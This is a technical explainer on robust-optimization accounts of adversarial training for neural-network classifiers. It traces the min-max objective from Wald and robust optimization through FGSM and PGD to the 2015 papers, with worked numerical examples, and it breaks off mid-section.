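# Robust-optimization accounts of adversarial training before the 2017 saddle-point paper

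## What does it mean to train a classifier against the worst case?

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model so that small, deliberate changes to an input do not cause wrong answers. For each training example, the procedure looks for a nearby input on which the model does badly, then adjusts the model to do better on that input. Mathematically, this is a minimization problem with a maximization problem inside it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made that formula the standard basis of the field, but three papers had already applied it to neural networks in November 2015.

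An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes make image-recognition networks misclassify. A conference paper from the same year, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* by Biggio, Corona and colleagues (online since 2017), used gradients to build inputs that evade several widely used kinds of classifier. In Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a classifier labels a photograph "pig" with 91% confidence. After a noise-like pattern, scaled down by a factor of 200, is added to the photograph, the classifier labels it "airliner" with 99% confidence.

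### Loss and ordinary training

A classifier assigns a label to an input x, which is a list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses. The label depends on the classifier's parameters θ, which are a handful of numbers in a simple model and millions or more in a neural network. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the model with parameters θ does on input x when the correct label is y. The loss is close to zero when the model is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong.

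Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ L(θ, xᵢ, yᵢ)

Textbooks call this empirical risk minimization. In practice it means gradient descent, which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss (the list of its slopes, one per parameter) and moves the parameters slightly downhill.

This formula includes the loss only at the training points. A model can have almost no loss on a training photograph and a very large loss on an identical-looking one outside the training set, and the average will be the same as for a model that handles both well.

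### How much the adversary may change

To fix this, training needs a definition of "nearby". Write the change to an input as δ, so that the model receives x + δ. The perturbation budget ε is the largest size of δ that the adversary may use, and a norm is a rule for measuring that size. Three norms matter here:

- The max norm is the largest change to any single coordinate.
- The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares.
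- The sum of absolute values adds up the sizes of all the changes.

For δ = (0.25, −0.1) these come to 0.25, about 0.27 and 0.35.

The points within ε of x form a norm ball. With two coordinates, the ball is a square under the max norm, a disc under the Euclidean norm and a diamond under the sum of absolute values. Under the max norm, an adversary can change every pixel of an image slightly, while under the sum of absolute values, the total change is limited but can all be made to one pixel.

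It also means that budgets in different norms are not comparable. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels. Changing every pixel by 0.25 changes the image by 0.25 in the max norm and by 7 in the Euclidean norm.

The set of inputs that the adversary may substitute for a training point is called the uncertainty set, a term from robust optimization, the branch of mathematics that looks for decisions that hold up when the data are slightly off. The uncertainty set is usually a norm ball, though it need not be. Ideally it would be something like "every image that a person would call the same", but nobody knows how to define that set formally. Mądry and Kolter list small rotations and shifts as other candidates and call the choice an important question, but do not pursue it. Any sensible definition should at least include small norm balls.

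### The min-max objective

Now replace the loss at each training point by the highest loss anywhere in its uncertainty set:

minimize over θ: (1/n) Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ]

This is the min-max objective. Mądry and colleagues write it with an expectation over the data distribution instead of the average, and call it a saddle point problem.

Training against the worst case splits into two problems. The inner maximization holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed input with the highest loss, which is the problem of attacking the model. The outer minimization adjusts the parameters θ to lower the loss at the inputs found by the inner search. Training alternates between the two. Each round finds a bad input for each example in a small batch, takes one gradient step on θ using those inputs as the training data, and then the next round starts with the new θ.

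Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the adversary moves second. It knows the model's parameters and picks a separate δ for each example. A model that does well on this objective therefore does well against an opponent with full knowledge of the model.

Training against the worst case is appealing because a good solution comes with a guarantee. If the loss is small at the worst allowed input, it is small at every allowed input, including those that some future attack would find. But this guarantee holds only if the computed maximum is the true maximum. An attack that finds a loss of 3 proves that the worst loss is at least 3, but the worst loss could be higher. A model with a low loss under a weak attack may therefore have a high loss under a stronger one.

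For a neural network, the inner maximization is hard because the loss, as a function of the input, can have many separate peaks, and no practical method checks them all during training.

### Replacing the loss by a straight line

The cheap way out is linearization: pretend that near x the loss is a flat slope. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, one slope per coordinate, with the parameters held fixed. (The gradient in ordinary training is with respect to the parameters. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for gradients in networks, computes either.) The first-order Taylor expansion is

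L(θ, x + δ, y) ≈ L(θ, x, y) + g·δ

where g·δ, the inner product, multiplies the two lists coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results. The first term on the right does not involve δ. So the adversary's problem shrinks to making g·δ as large as possible while keeping ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The δ that maximizes g·δ always has size ε, because stretching a smaller δ with positive g·δ to size ε makes g·δ larger. Its direction depends on the norm used to measure size.

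Under the max norm, each coordinate can change by up to ε regardless of the others. The linearized loss is therefore largest when every coordinate moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. This gives δ = ε·sign(g), where sign replaces each entry of g with +1 if it is positive, −1 if it is negative, and 0 if it is 0. The linearized loss rises by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of g.

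Under the Euclidean norm, g·δ equals the length of g times the length of δ times the cosine of the angle between them. It is therefore largest when δ points in the same direction as g, and the gain is ε times the length of g.

If the budget limits the sum of the absolute values of the changes, each unit of change to a coordinate produces a gain equal to the size of the slope there. The largest gain comes from using the whole budget on the coordinate with the steepest slope, and it equals ε times the size of that slope.

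In each case the gain is ε times the dual norm of g, which is the largest inner product of g with any vector of norm at most one. The max norm and the sum of absolute values are duals of each other, and the Euclidean norm is its own dual.

The max-norm solution is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

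x_adv = x + ε·sign(g)

Computing an FGSM input takes one extra forward and backward pass through the network, so training on these inputs takes roughly twice as long as ordinary training. In lecture slides from Purdue University, Chan (2020) also gives the Euclidean version, x + ε·g/‖g‖₂, which requires the same amount of computation.

The dual norm also explains why imperceptible changes can do so much damage. If the slopes in g have average size m and there are d coordinates, the max-norm gain is ε·m·d, which grows with the number of pixels even though the change to each pixel stays at ε. Random noise of the same size has no such effect, because its positive and negative effects mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues checked this on MNIST by training a network with random noise of +ε or −ε on every pixel. It still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM images, hardly better than the 89.4% for a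 network trained without noise.

### A worked example with two features

Logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers, multiplies each input coordinate by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts label +1 if the total is positive and −1 if it is negative. The margin is the total times the correct label, so it is positive when the prediction is right. The loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)), where log is the natural logarithm.

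Take weights w = (2, −1), input x = (1, 0.5) and correct label +1. The margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and the loss is log(1 + exp(−1.5)) = 0.201. The model gives the correct label a probability of about 82%.

The gradient of this loss with respect to the input is −w times a positive number (0.182 at this point), so g = (−0.365, 0.182), with signs (−1, +1). With a max-norm budget of 0.25, FGSM lowers the first coordinate by 0.25 and raises the second by 0.25, which moves the input to (0.75, 0.75). The margin there is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, a drop of 0.25 × (2 + 1), the budget times the dual norm of the weights. The loss rises to 0.387, and the probability of the correct label drops to about 68%.

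The same budget of 0.25 does less in the other two norms, because their balls fit inside the max-norm square:

| Budget of 0.25 measured in | Worst input | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No perturbation | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.201 |
| Max norm | (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 | 0.387 |
| Euclidean norm | (0.776, 0.612) | 0.941 | 0.329 |
| Sum of absolute values | (0.75, 0.5) | 1.0 | 0.313 |

None of these inputs changes the predicted label. Under the max norm, changing it would require a budget above 0.5. The min-max objective still penalizes the lost margin.

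One gradient step of the outer minimization, with step size 1 and the input (0.75, 0.75) in place of the original, moves the weights to about (2.24, −0.76) and lowers the worst-case loss under the max norm from 0.387 to 0.285. An ordinary training step with the same step size, computed at the original input, moves the weights to about (2.18, −0.91) and lowers the worst-case loss only to about 0.33. The ordinary step raises the margin at x, but it also raises the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to about 3.09, which lets the adversary reduce the margin slightly more. The adversarial step keeps the sum at 3 because it increases the first weight and decreases the absolute value of the second by the same amount.

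### When one step is enough

In the example, FGSM found the true worst input, (0.75, 0.75), even though the linear approximation underestimated the loss there. It predicted a loss of 0.338, and the actual loss is 0.387.

This holds for any linear model, because the loss depends on the input only through the margin and always rises as the margin falls. The margin is a linear function of the input, so the direction that lowers it fastest is the same everywhere, and a gradient taken at x points the right way across the whole ball. The inner maximization then disappears from the formula. Under the max norm, the worst-case loss is the ordinary loss with the margin reduced by ε times the sum of absolute weights, a term that also has a regularizing effect. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, note that for linear models the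 whole problem is convex, so any local minimum the outer minimization finds is also a global one.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on unmodified images and 99% on FGSM inputs with ε = 0.25, which for this model are the worst inputs in the max-norm ball.

A neural network bends. Add to the two-feature model a single hidden unit of a common kind, a rectified linear unit, which outputs zero until its input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Let the new total be

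2x₁ − x₂ − 10·max(0, x₁ − 1.1)

At (1, 0.5) the hidden unit outputs zero, so the margin, the loss and the gradient are the same as before. FGSM again moves to (0.75, 0.75), where the loss is 0.387. But once x₁ passes 1.1, the hidden unit switches on and the margin drops steeply. At (1.25, 0.75), which is within the same budget, the margin is 0.25 and the loss is 0.576. The gradient at the starting point does not reflect this drop, so FGSM moves x₁ in the wrong direction.

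Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is the standard multi-step alternative. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss, so it climbs.) Starting from a point x⁰ in the uncertainty set, it repeats

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α·sign(gᵗ) )

where gᵗ is the gradient at the current point xᵗ, α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection, which returns a point that has left the uncertainty set to the nearest point inside it. For a max-norm ball the projection just clips each coordinate to within ε of its original value. On the plain logistic regression with α = 0.1, PGD goes from (1, 0.5) to (0.9, 0.6), then (0.8, 0.7), then (0.7, 0.8), which the projection clips to (0.75, 0.75). That is FGSM's answer at three times the cost.

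On a network the extra gradients can pay for themselves, since each step follows the slope where the search now is. They still guarantee nothing. On the model with the hidden unit, PGD from the original input slides to (0.75, 0.75) and stays there. Starting instead from a random point in the square, it has a 30% chance of beginning beyond x₁ = 1.1, and from there it climbs to the true worst input. Ten random starts find it about 97% of the time. How much a single step misses on real networks is an empirical matter, and it bears directly on the three papers of 2015, all of which used a first-order approximation to make the inner maximization affordable:

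- *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, by Huang, Xu and colleagues: November 2015.
- *Understanding Adversarial Training*, by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban: 17 November 2015.
- *A unified gradient regularization family for adversarial examples*, by Lyu, Huang and Liang: November 2015, with a publication date of 5 January 2016 in the proceedings of the IEEE International Conference on Data Mining.

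## Who had posed learning as a worst-case problem before 2015?

The min-max form was about 75 years old when researchers first applied it to neural networks. Mądry and colleagues trace it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who first published on the idea in 1939. Between then and 2015, optimization researchers built a discipline around it, and machine-learning researchers applied it to linear models, where they could often solve the inner maximization exactly.

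### Wald's maximum risk

Wald treated statistics as the problem of making decisions from data. According to the International Encyclopedia of the Social Sciences' *Abraham Wald* (2008), his 1939 paper set up a framework that covered both estimation and hypothesis testing, and introduced the principle of minimizing the maximum risk.

In Wald's framework, a decision rule takes the data and returns a decision. A weight function, the forerunner of today's loss function, measures how bad each decision is under each possible truth. The risk of a rule is its expected loss, which depends on the probability distribution that produced the data, and the statistician does not know that distribution. Wald proposed finding each rule's highest risk over all the distributions that might be true, then choosing the rule whose highest risk is lowest. He stated this principle in the title of his 1945 paper,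 *Statistical decision functions which minimize the maximum risk*.

Protecting against the worst case can reduce accuracy in easy cases. Suppose you estimate a coin's chance p of landing heads from 100 tosses, and define an estimate's risk as its expected squared error. The obvious estimate, heads/100, has risk p(1−p)/100, which peaks at 0.0025 for a fair coin. The estimate (heads + 5)/110 has a risk of about 0.0021 for every p, so its maximum risk is lower. But it does much worse on a coin that almost always lands the same way, where heads/100 has almost no error.

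Wald considers the worst case over the distribution behind the whole dataset. In adversarial training, the adversary changes each input separately, within a small distance of its original value. The "minimize the maximum" part of the objective therefore goes back to Wald, but the uncertainty set around the data has a different source.

### Robust optimization

The worst-case approach comes from robust optimization. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) opens with a linear program, a problem of minimizing a linear cost subject to linear constraints. The program, PILOT4, comes from a standard library of test problems and has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. One constraint contains coefficients such as −15.79081 and −84.644257. Coefficients like these usually describe technological processes or forecasts of demand, and nobody knows them to seven digits. If they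 are wrong by up to 0.1%, the solution that was optimal for the stated coefficients can violate the constraint by as much as 450% of its right-hand side.

This closely resembles an adversarial example, except that in PILOT4 random errors are nearly as bad as deliberate ones. In 1,000 random draws, the solution violated the constraint half the time, and by more than 150% in 18% of the draws. Random noise mostly cancels out on images, but it cancels much less in the PILOT4 constraint because only eight of the variables involved are nonzero at the solution.

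The remedy is to optimize against every version of the data in an uncertainty set U:

minimize over x: [ maximum over data in U of cost(x, data) ], with every constraint satisfied for all data in U

Ben-Tal and colleagues call this the robust counterpart of the original problem. They assume that the decision maker fixes x before knowing the true data, and is responsible for the consequences only if the data falls inside the uncertainty set U. Both assumptions also apply to adversarial training, where the parameters are fixed before the attack and the guarantee covers only attacks within that set.

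Ben-Tal and colleagues argue against putting a probability distribution on the errors because the distribution is usually hard to identify and the resulting problems are rarely tractable. The robust counterpart of a linear program, by contrast, is tractable under mild conditions on U, such as convexity. In their tests, protecting the library's problems against 0.1% errors worsened the optimal value by less than 1% in every case.

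### Least squares with an uncertain data matrix

El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, applied this approach to least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear model to numerical targets. They found that guarding against the worst case amounts to a familiar form of regularization, adding a penalty on the size of the weights to the training loss. The short proof below follows the pattern in Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*.

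Let X be the data matrix, with one row per training example and one column per feature. Let y be the list of targets and w the weights. The model predicts Xw, and its errors are r = y − Xw. Ordinary least squares picks the w that minimizes ‖r‖, the Euclidean length of r.

Now an adversary may add a matrix Δ to X. The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the adversary must keep ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ. (I.e. ρ is one budget for the whole dataset, unlike ε, which limits the change to a single input.) The robust problem is

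minimize over w: [ maximum over ‖Δ‖_F ≤ ρ of ‖y − (X + Δ)w‖ ]

**The adversary can add at most ρ‖w‖ to the length of the error vector.** The new error vector is r − Δw, whose length is at most ‖r‖ + ‖Δw‖ by the triangle inequality. Each entry of Δw is the inner product of one row of Δ with w, so its size is at most the length of that row times ‖w‖. Squaring these bounds, summing them and taking the square root gives ‖Δw‖ ≤ ‖Δ‖_F‖w‖ ≤ ρ‖w‖.

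**The adversary can reach that bound.** Let u = r/‖r‖ be the direction of the errors (or any vector of length one, if r is zero), and take

Δ* = −ρ u wᵀ / ‖w‖

where u wᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢwⱼ. Its Frobenius norm is ‖u‖‖w‖ = ‖w‖, so Δ* uses exactly the budget ρ. Since wᵀw = ‖w‖², we get Δ*w = −ρ‖w‖u. The new errors are r + ρ‖w‖u, which point in the same direction as before and have length ‖r‖ + ρ‖w‖. If w is zero, changing X has no effect and the formula still holds.

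The maximum is therefore exactly ‖r‖ + ρ‖w‖, and the robust problem becomes

minimize over w: ‖y − Xw‖ + ρ‖w‖

The adversary has disappeared, and its budget has become the strength of the penalty.

For example, suppose a model misses two targets by 3 and 4, its weights have length 5, and ρ = 0.1. The error vector has length 5, and its worst-case length is 5 + 0.1 × 5 = 5.5. The adversary reaches this by changing the first example by 0.06 and the second by 0.08, which raises the misses to 3.3 and 4.4. It makes the larger change to the example that the model already fits worse.

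The usual version, ridge regression (also called Tikhonov regularization), squares both terms and minimizes ‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖². Setting the gradients of the two problems to zero shows that they have the same solution when λ = ρ‖r‖/‖w‖, where r and w are taken at that solution and are both nonzero. So λ depends on the solution as well as on the budget ρ.

### Other uncertainty sets give other penalties

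Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, gave each feature its own budget by letting the adversary change column j of the data matrix by a vector of length at most cⱼ. The adversary does the most damage by pushing every column along the direction of the errors, which adds a penalty equal to the sum of cⱼ|wⱼ| over the features. When all the cⱼ are equal, this is the lasso, a popular method that sets many weights to exactly zero.

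This gives the penalty a physical meaning, since cⱼ is the size of the measurement error in feature j. It also offers an explanation for the zero weights. Roughly, a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays relevant under every allowed disturbance. The result now appears in textbooks such as *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026).

For classification, the corresponding result is about the support vector machine, a linear classifier trained with the hinge loss max(0, 1 − margin) plus a penalty on the weights. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, proved that the penalty is equivalent to an adversary with a budget c for the sum of the changes to all training examples. The argument again has two halves:

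- A change of size s to one example lowers its margin by at most s times the dual norm of the weights. The hinge loss never rises faster than the margin falls, so the total loss rises by at most c times the dual norm.
- If no linear classifier gets every training example right, at least one example is on the wrong side. Its loss rises one-for-one as its margin falls, so an adversary that spends the whole budget there reaches the bound.

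A 2008 paper on worst-case learning gives motives that would fit a paper on adversarial examples today. An image classifier should give a consistent answer when the image changes slightly, and spammers alter their messages to get past filters.

The spam example comes from Globerson and Roweis (2006), *Nightmare at Test Time*. The adversary deletes features from an input once the classifier is in use, as when a spammer leaves out telltale words. For a linear classifier, deleting a feature removes its term from the total, so the worst choice of K deletions removes the K terms that most favor the correct label. Globerson and Roweis used quadratic programming to train classifiers to be as resilient as possible to such deletions, and tested them on spam filtering and handwritten digits. The uncertainty set is a finite list of damaged copies of the input rather than a norm ball. But the adversary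 attacks individual inputs at test time, so this work is closer in spirit to the 2015 papers than the regression results are.

### One budget for the dataset or one per example?

The min-max objective of 2015 gives each example its own budget ε. Earlier robust classifiers had done the same, but Xu and colleagues considered this approach overly conservative because it lets the adversary apply the worst perturbation to every example at once. They got their equivalence by making the examples share a budget.

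When each example has a separate budget, the worst-case loss usually no longer equals the original loss plus a penalty on the length of the weights. In least squares, for example, suppose the adversary can increase each miss by 0.5 (the budget ε times the length of the weights). Misses of 3 and 4, which have length 5, become 3.5 and 4.5, with length 5.70. Misses of 0 and 5, which also have length 5, become 0.5 and 5.5, with length 5.52. The weights have the same length in both cases, so a penalty on that length would add the same amount to each and could not produce both results.

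Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out when the equivalence holds for this family of regression problems. With a separate budget for each example, it holds if the loss is the sum of the absolute errors or the largest error, but fails if the loss is the Euclidean length of the errors. If every entry of the data matrix can change by up to ε, which is the max-norm budget of FGSM, the worst case adds between ε‖w‖₁ and √n·ε‖w‖₁ to the Euclidean loss, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and n is the number of examples. With 10,000 examples, these bounds differ by a factor of 100. They also showed that where the equivalence fails, the robust and penalized problems may have no solution in common at any penalty strength.

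So adversarial training is not just a weight penalty under another name, even for linear regression.

### Where the penalty goes in logistic regression

Goodfellow and colleagues reached the same issue from the direction of neural networks in December 2014. For logistic regression with a max-norm budget, they solved the inner maximization and obtained this training loss, averaged over the examples:

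log(1 + exp( ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b) ))

Here b is a constant that the model adds to its total. (In the printed formula the label y also multiplies ε‖w‖₁, which is right only for the label +1.)

An ordinary weight penalty would add a multiple of ‖w‖₁ outside the logarithm. Putting it inside makes a real difference. Take the two-feature model from before, with weights (2, −1) and ε = 0.25, so that ε‖w‖₁ = 0.75:

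| Margin of the example | Ordinary loss | Worst-case loss | Added by the adversary | Added by an ordinary penalty of 0.25‖w‖₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.007 | 5.753 | 0.746 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.201 | 0.387 | 0.185 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.75 |

When the model is confidently right, the adversary can hardly hurt it, and the extra loss from adversarial training fades away. An ordinary weight penalty never fades, so Goodfellow and colleagues describe it as more "worst case" than adversarial training. They also warn that if the model is too simple to fit the data well, the extra loss does not fade, and adversarial training makes the poor fit worse.

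Most of the recent exact theory of adversarial training starts from losses of this form, because researchers can remove the inner maximization when the model is linear. Ribeiro and colleagues use this to build fast training algorithms. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024), Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues use it to calculate the trained classifier's error under attack. They assume Gaussian inputs, with labels from a hidden linear rule plus noise, and get an exact result in the limit where the numbers of examples and features grow together at a fixed ratio. The error under attack is the ordinary error plus the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie close enough to the decision boundary for the adversary to push them across.

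Their uncertainty set is an ellipsoid, so the training adversary can perturb the data more in some directions than in others. They found that protecting against perturbations in some directions lowers clean accuracy, while protecting against others does not. This depends on the data having several types of feature. If all the features are of one type and there is plenty of data, the shape of the ellipsoid makes no difference. The trade-off between accuracy and robustness therefore varies by direction even in a linear model, but this result is about idealized data, and I would not use it to estimate numbers for real images.

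### What a network takes away

These exact results hold because the model is linear, and the adversary therefore needs to know only the weights. For a network, there is no general formula for the worst case and no fixed penalty on the weights that can replace it. The closest analogue, a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, is only an approximation. The outer minimization is also no longer convex.

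Goodfellow and colleagues found that a weight penalty can be a poor substitute for adversarial training. They trained maxout networks (whose hidden units each output the largest of several linear functions) on MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. When they instead penalized the absolute values of the first layer's weights, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong and left the network with more than 5% error on its training data. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit.

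"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argued that adversarial training was better suited to neural networks than to linear models. A linear model cannot be flat around each training point and also give different answers at different points, while a network with a hidden layer can, at least in principle. On this view, linear models had the least to gain from adversarial training, even though they were the ones for which it had an exact theory.

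For networks they used a mixed loss:

α·L(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)·L(θ, x + ε·sign(g), y)

with α = 0.5, so half the weight is on the clean input and half on its FGSM version. They recomputed the FGSM inputs throughout training, to keep up with the changing network. Their results on MNIST were:

- For a maxout network that already used dropout, a standard regularization method, the error on clean test images fell from 0.94% to 0.84%.
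- They then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer and used error on adversarial validation images to decide when to stop training. Over five runs the clean error averaged 0.782%. Without adversarial training the larger network had 1.14%.
- The error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the adversarially trained network did get one wrong, its average confidence was still 81.4%.

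The improvement on clean images is solid evidence that adversarial training works as a regularizer. The 17.9% error rate is weaker evidence of robustness, because FGSM was also the attack used in training, and a stronger attack could cause many more errors.

Goodfellow and colleagues remark that adversarial training "can be seen as minimizing the worst case error" on data that an adversary perturbs. In the same paragraph, they also interpret it as a game against an adversary, as minimizing an upper bound on the expected loss under random noise, and as a form of active learning in which the model selects new points to be labeled.

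Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy did not develop the worst-case reading any further. They did not write a min-max objective for a general model or derive their algorithm from one. Their mixed loss would differ from that objective even if FGSM always found the worst input, because half of the loss is computed on the unperturbed input. They also worried that the sign function has no useful derivative, so gradient descent cannot anticipate how the adversary will react to a change in the parameters. The min-max objective largely removes this worry, because if the inner maximization has a single exact solution, the correct gradient for the parameters is the one computed with that input held fixed.

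They could have drawn much of this from the older literature, but their reference list includes no work on robust optimization. It also omits Wald and the results on the lasso and support vector machines.

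## What did "Learning with a Strong Adversary" propose and show?

Huang and colleagues, at the University of Alberta, took the step that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy had stopped short of. They wrote down the worst-case loss for a general network and a general loss function, and derived a training procedure from it. Their objective is

minimize over g: Σᵢ [ maximum over ‖rᵢ‖ ≤ c of ℓ(g(xᵢ + rᵢ), yᵢ) ]

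where g is the function that the network computes. With θ for the network's parameters, δ for r and ε for c, this is the min-max objective. (It has a sum in place of an average, which does not change the solution.)

Huang and colleagues criticized earlier methods as heuristics. In October 2015, for example, Arild Nøkland had suggested training only on perturbed inputs, but gave no analysis showing that the resulting classifiers would be robust. Their explicit objective makes the goal clear. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the objective counts the training examples that an adversary can make the network misclassify. That count has no useful gradient, so in practice ℓ is a smooth loss instead.

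An appendix to the paper returns to logistic regression and its exact worst-case loss. (The paper prints the logistic loss with the wrong sign, as −log(1 + exp(−z)), and minimizing that would reward wrong answers. The proofs require a convex, decreasing loss, such as log(1 + exp(−z)).) Huang and colleagues proved that the whole training problem is still convex, but that the adversary's contribution on its own is not convex. For a single example with x = 1, label +1 and ε = 0.5, the amount the adversary adds to the loss rises and then falls as the weight grows. It is 0 when the weight is 0, about 0.19 when the weight is 1.8, and only 0.007 when the weight is 10.

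Huang and colleagues also looked at data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression has no solution there, because scaling up the weights always lowers the loss. If the gap between the two classes is less than 2ε, the adversary can close it, and the best weights are finite. If the gap is wider, the weights can still grow without bound, which an ordinary penalty on the weights would prevent. They therefore call learning with an adversary a weaker form of regularization.

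### The training loop

At each step, the algorithm computes a perturbation from the gradient with respect to each input, rescales it to Euclidean length ε and adds it to the input. It then updates the parameters on the perturbed inputs alone, as the min-max objective requires, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues' mixed loss also includes clean inputs.

The update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on the parameters. Huang and colleagues justified this by proving that, wherever the worst-case loss is differentiable, its gradient equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst input.

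### Why the gradient at the worst input is enough

Here is a simplified version of the paper's argument. Let φ(θ) be the worst-case loss on one example, and let δ* be the worst perturbation at the current parameters θ₀. With δ* fixed, define ψ(θ) = L(θ, x + δ*, y).

For any θ, φ(θ) is at least ψ(θ), because δ* is one of the perturbations the maximum ranges over. The two are equal at θ₀, so φ − ψ has a minimum of zero there. If both functions are differentiable at θ₀, the gradient of φ − ψ is zero at that point, so φ and ψ have the same gradient there.

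To show that φ is usually differentiable, Huang and colleagues assumed that it is Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds some fixed bound. By Rademacher's theorem, such a function is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. *Assisting the Adversary to Improve GAN Training* (2020) contains a very similar result for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. That result extends a 2002 theorem by Milgrom and Segal and likewise concludes that the two gradients are equal if both exist.

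The proposition has a small gap, because it assumes only that the loss is differentiable almost everywhere, while the proof needs it to be differentiable at the worst input. Consider h(u, v) = −|u − v|, where the adversary picks u between −1 and 1. For any v in that range, the best choice is u = v, so the maximum is always 0 and its slope is 0. But h has a kink at u = v, so the gradient at the maximizer never exists. Rectified linear units also put kinks in a network's loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore uses a more general theorem, which replaces the gradient with a set of possible slopes.

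The other assumption, that δ* is the exact maximizer, matters more because the algorithm routinely violates it. In the earlier model with a hidden unit, whose total is 2x₁ − x₂ − 10·max(0, x₁ − 1.1), the worst input is (1.25, 0.75), with a loss of 0.576, but FGSM produces (0.75, 0.75). The hidden unit outputs zero there, so the gradient for its weight of −10 is also zero. Training on that input therefore doesn't change the weight that causes the high loss at the worst input. A gradient step of size 1 still lowers the worst-case loss to about 0.39 by changing the other two weights. The same step at the true worst input (with the threshold fixed at 1.1) lowers it to about 0.27 and also moves the −10 towards zero.

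So the proposition justifies an idealized algorithm. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) likewise acknowledges that the theory does not strictly apply to multi-step adversarial training because the inner maximization is inexact, though the method seems to work well in practice.

### What happens when two perturbations tie

Danskin's theorem, a classical result from 1966, gives the rate at which a maximum changes as the parameters move in a direction d. The rate is the largest inner product of d with the gradient at any maximizer. If there is only one maximizer, the gradient of the maximum is the gradient at that maximizer.

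Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger corollary from the theorem, that a step against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst-case loss as long as that gradient is not zero. In *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training*, Latorre, Krawczuk, Dadi and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample showing that the step can raise the worst-case loss even at an exact maximizer, however small the learning rate.

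Suppose, for example, that a network has two parameters and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1). A small step in the direction −(2, 1) lowers the first loss at a rate of 5 but raises the second at a rate of 1, so the larger of the two goes up. A small step against the second gradient also increases the larger loss, because it lowers the second loss but raises the first. A small step in the direction (0, −1), however, lowers both.

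Latorre and colleagues' remedy, Danskin's Descent Direction, uses several adversarial examples per input. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the method as searching for the best weighted combination of their gradients. In the case above, the best combination is one third of the first gradient plus two thirds of the second, which equals (0, 1).

This criticism does not apply to Huang and colleagues' proposition, which covers only points where the worst-case loss is differentiable and so excludes ties with conflicting gradients. Such ties have zero volume in parameter space, so randomly chosen parameters would almost never land on one. But training pushes down the highest peak of the loss, which tends to bring it level with the next highest, so the minimum of a worst-case loss often sits at a tie. For example, |x| is the larger of x and −x,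 and its minimum is at x = 0, where the two are equal.

It is unclear how much this matters for real networks. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs in ten classes, the new method made robustness rise faster early in training for networks with smooth activations and no batch normalization (rescaling the values inside a network to a standard mean and spread for each batch). But PGD training still did better for networks with rectified linear units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory cannot explain why. Their co-author Cevher (2023) writes in the lecture slides *Adversarial machine learning and generative adversarial networks* that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice. But near-ties look common. Slides from another of Cevher's talks, *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, show that attacks from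 different starting points end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses.

The inexact maximizer is probably the bigger concern for the 2015 algorithm, which took only one linearized step and so often did not find the true maximizer.

### Two ways to choose the perturbation

Huang and colleagues proposed two perturbations. Let αₖ be the probability the network gives to class k, Tₖ the gradient of αₖ with respect to the input, and y the correct class.

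The loss-based perturbation lowers α_y, the probability of the correct class, as fast as possible. Linearizing α_y gives

r = −ε·T_y/‖T_y‖₂ under the Euclidean norm, and r = −ε·sign(T_y) under the max norm.

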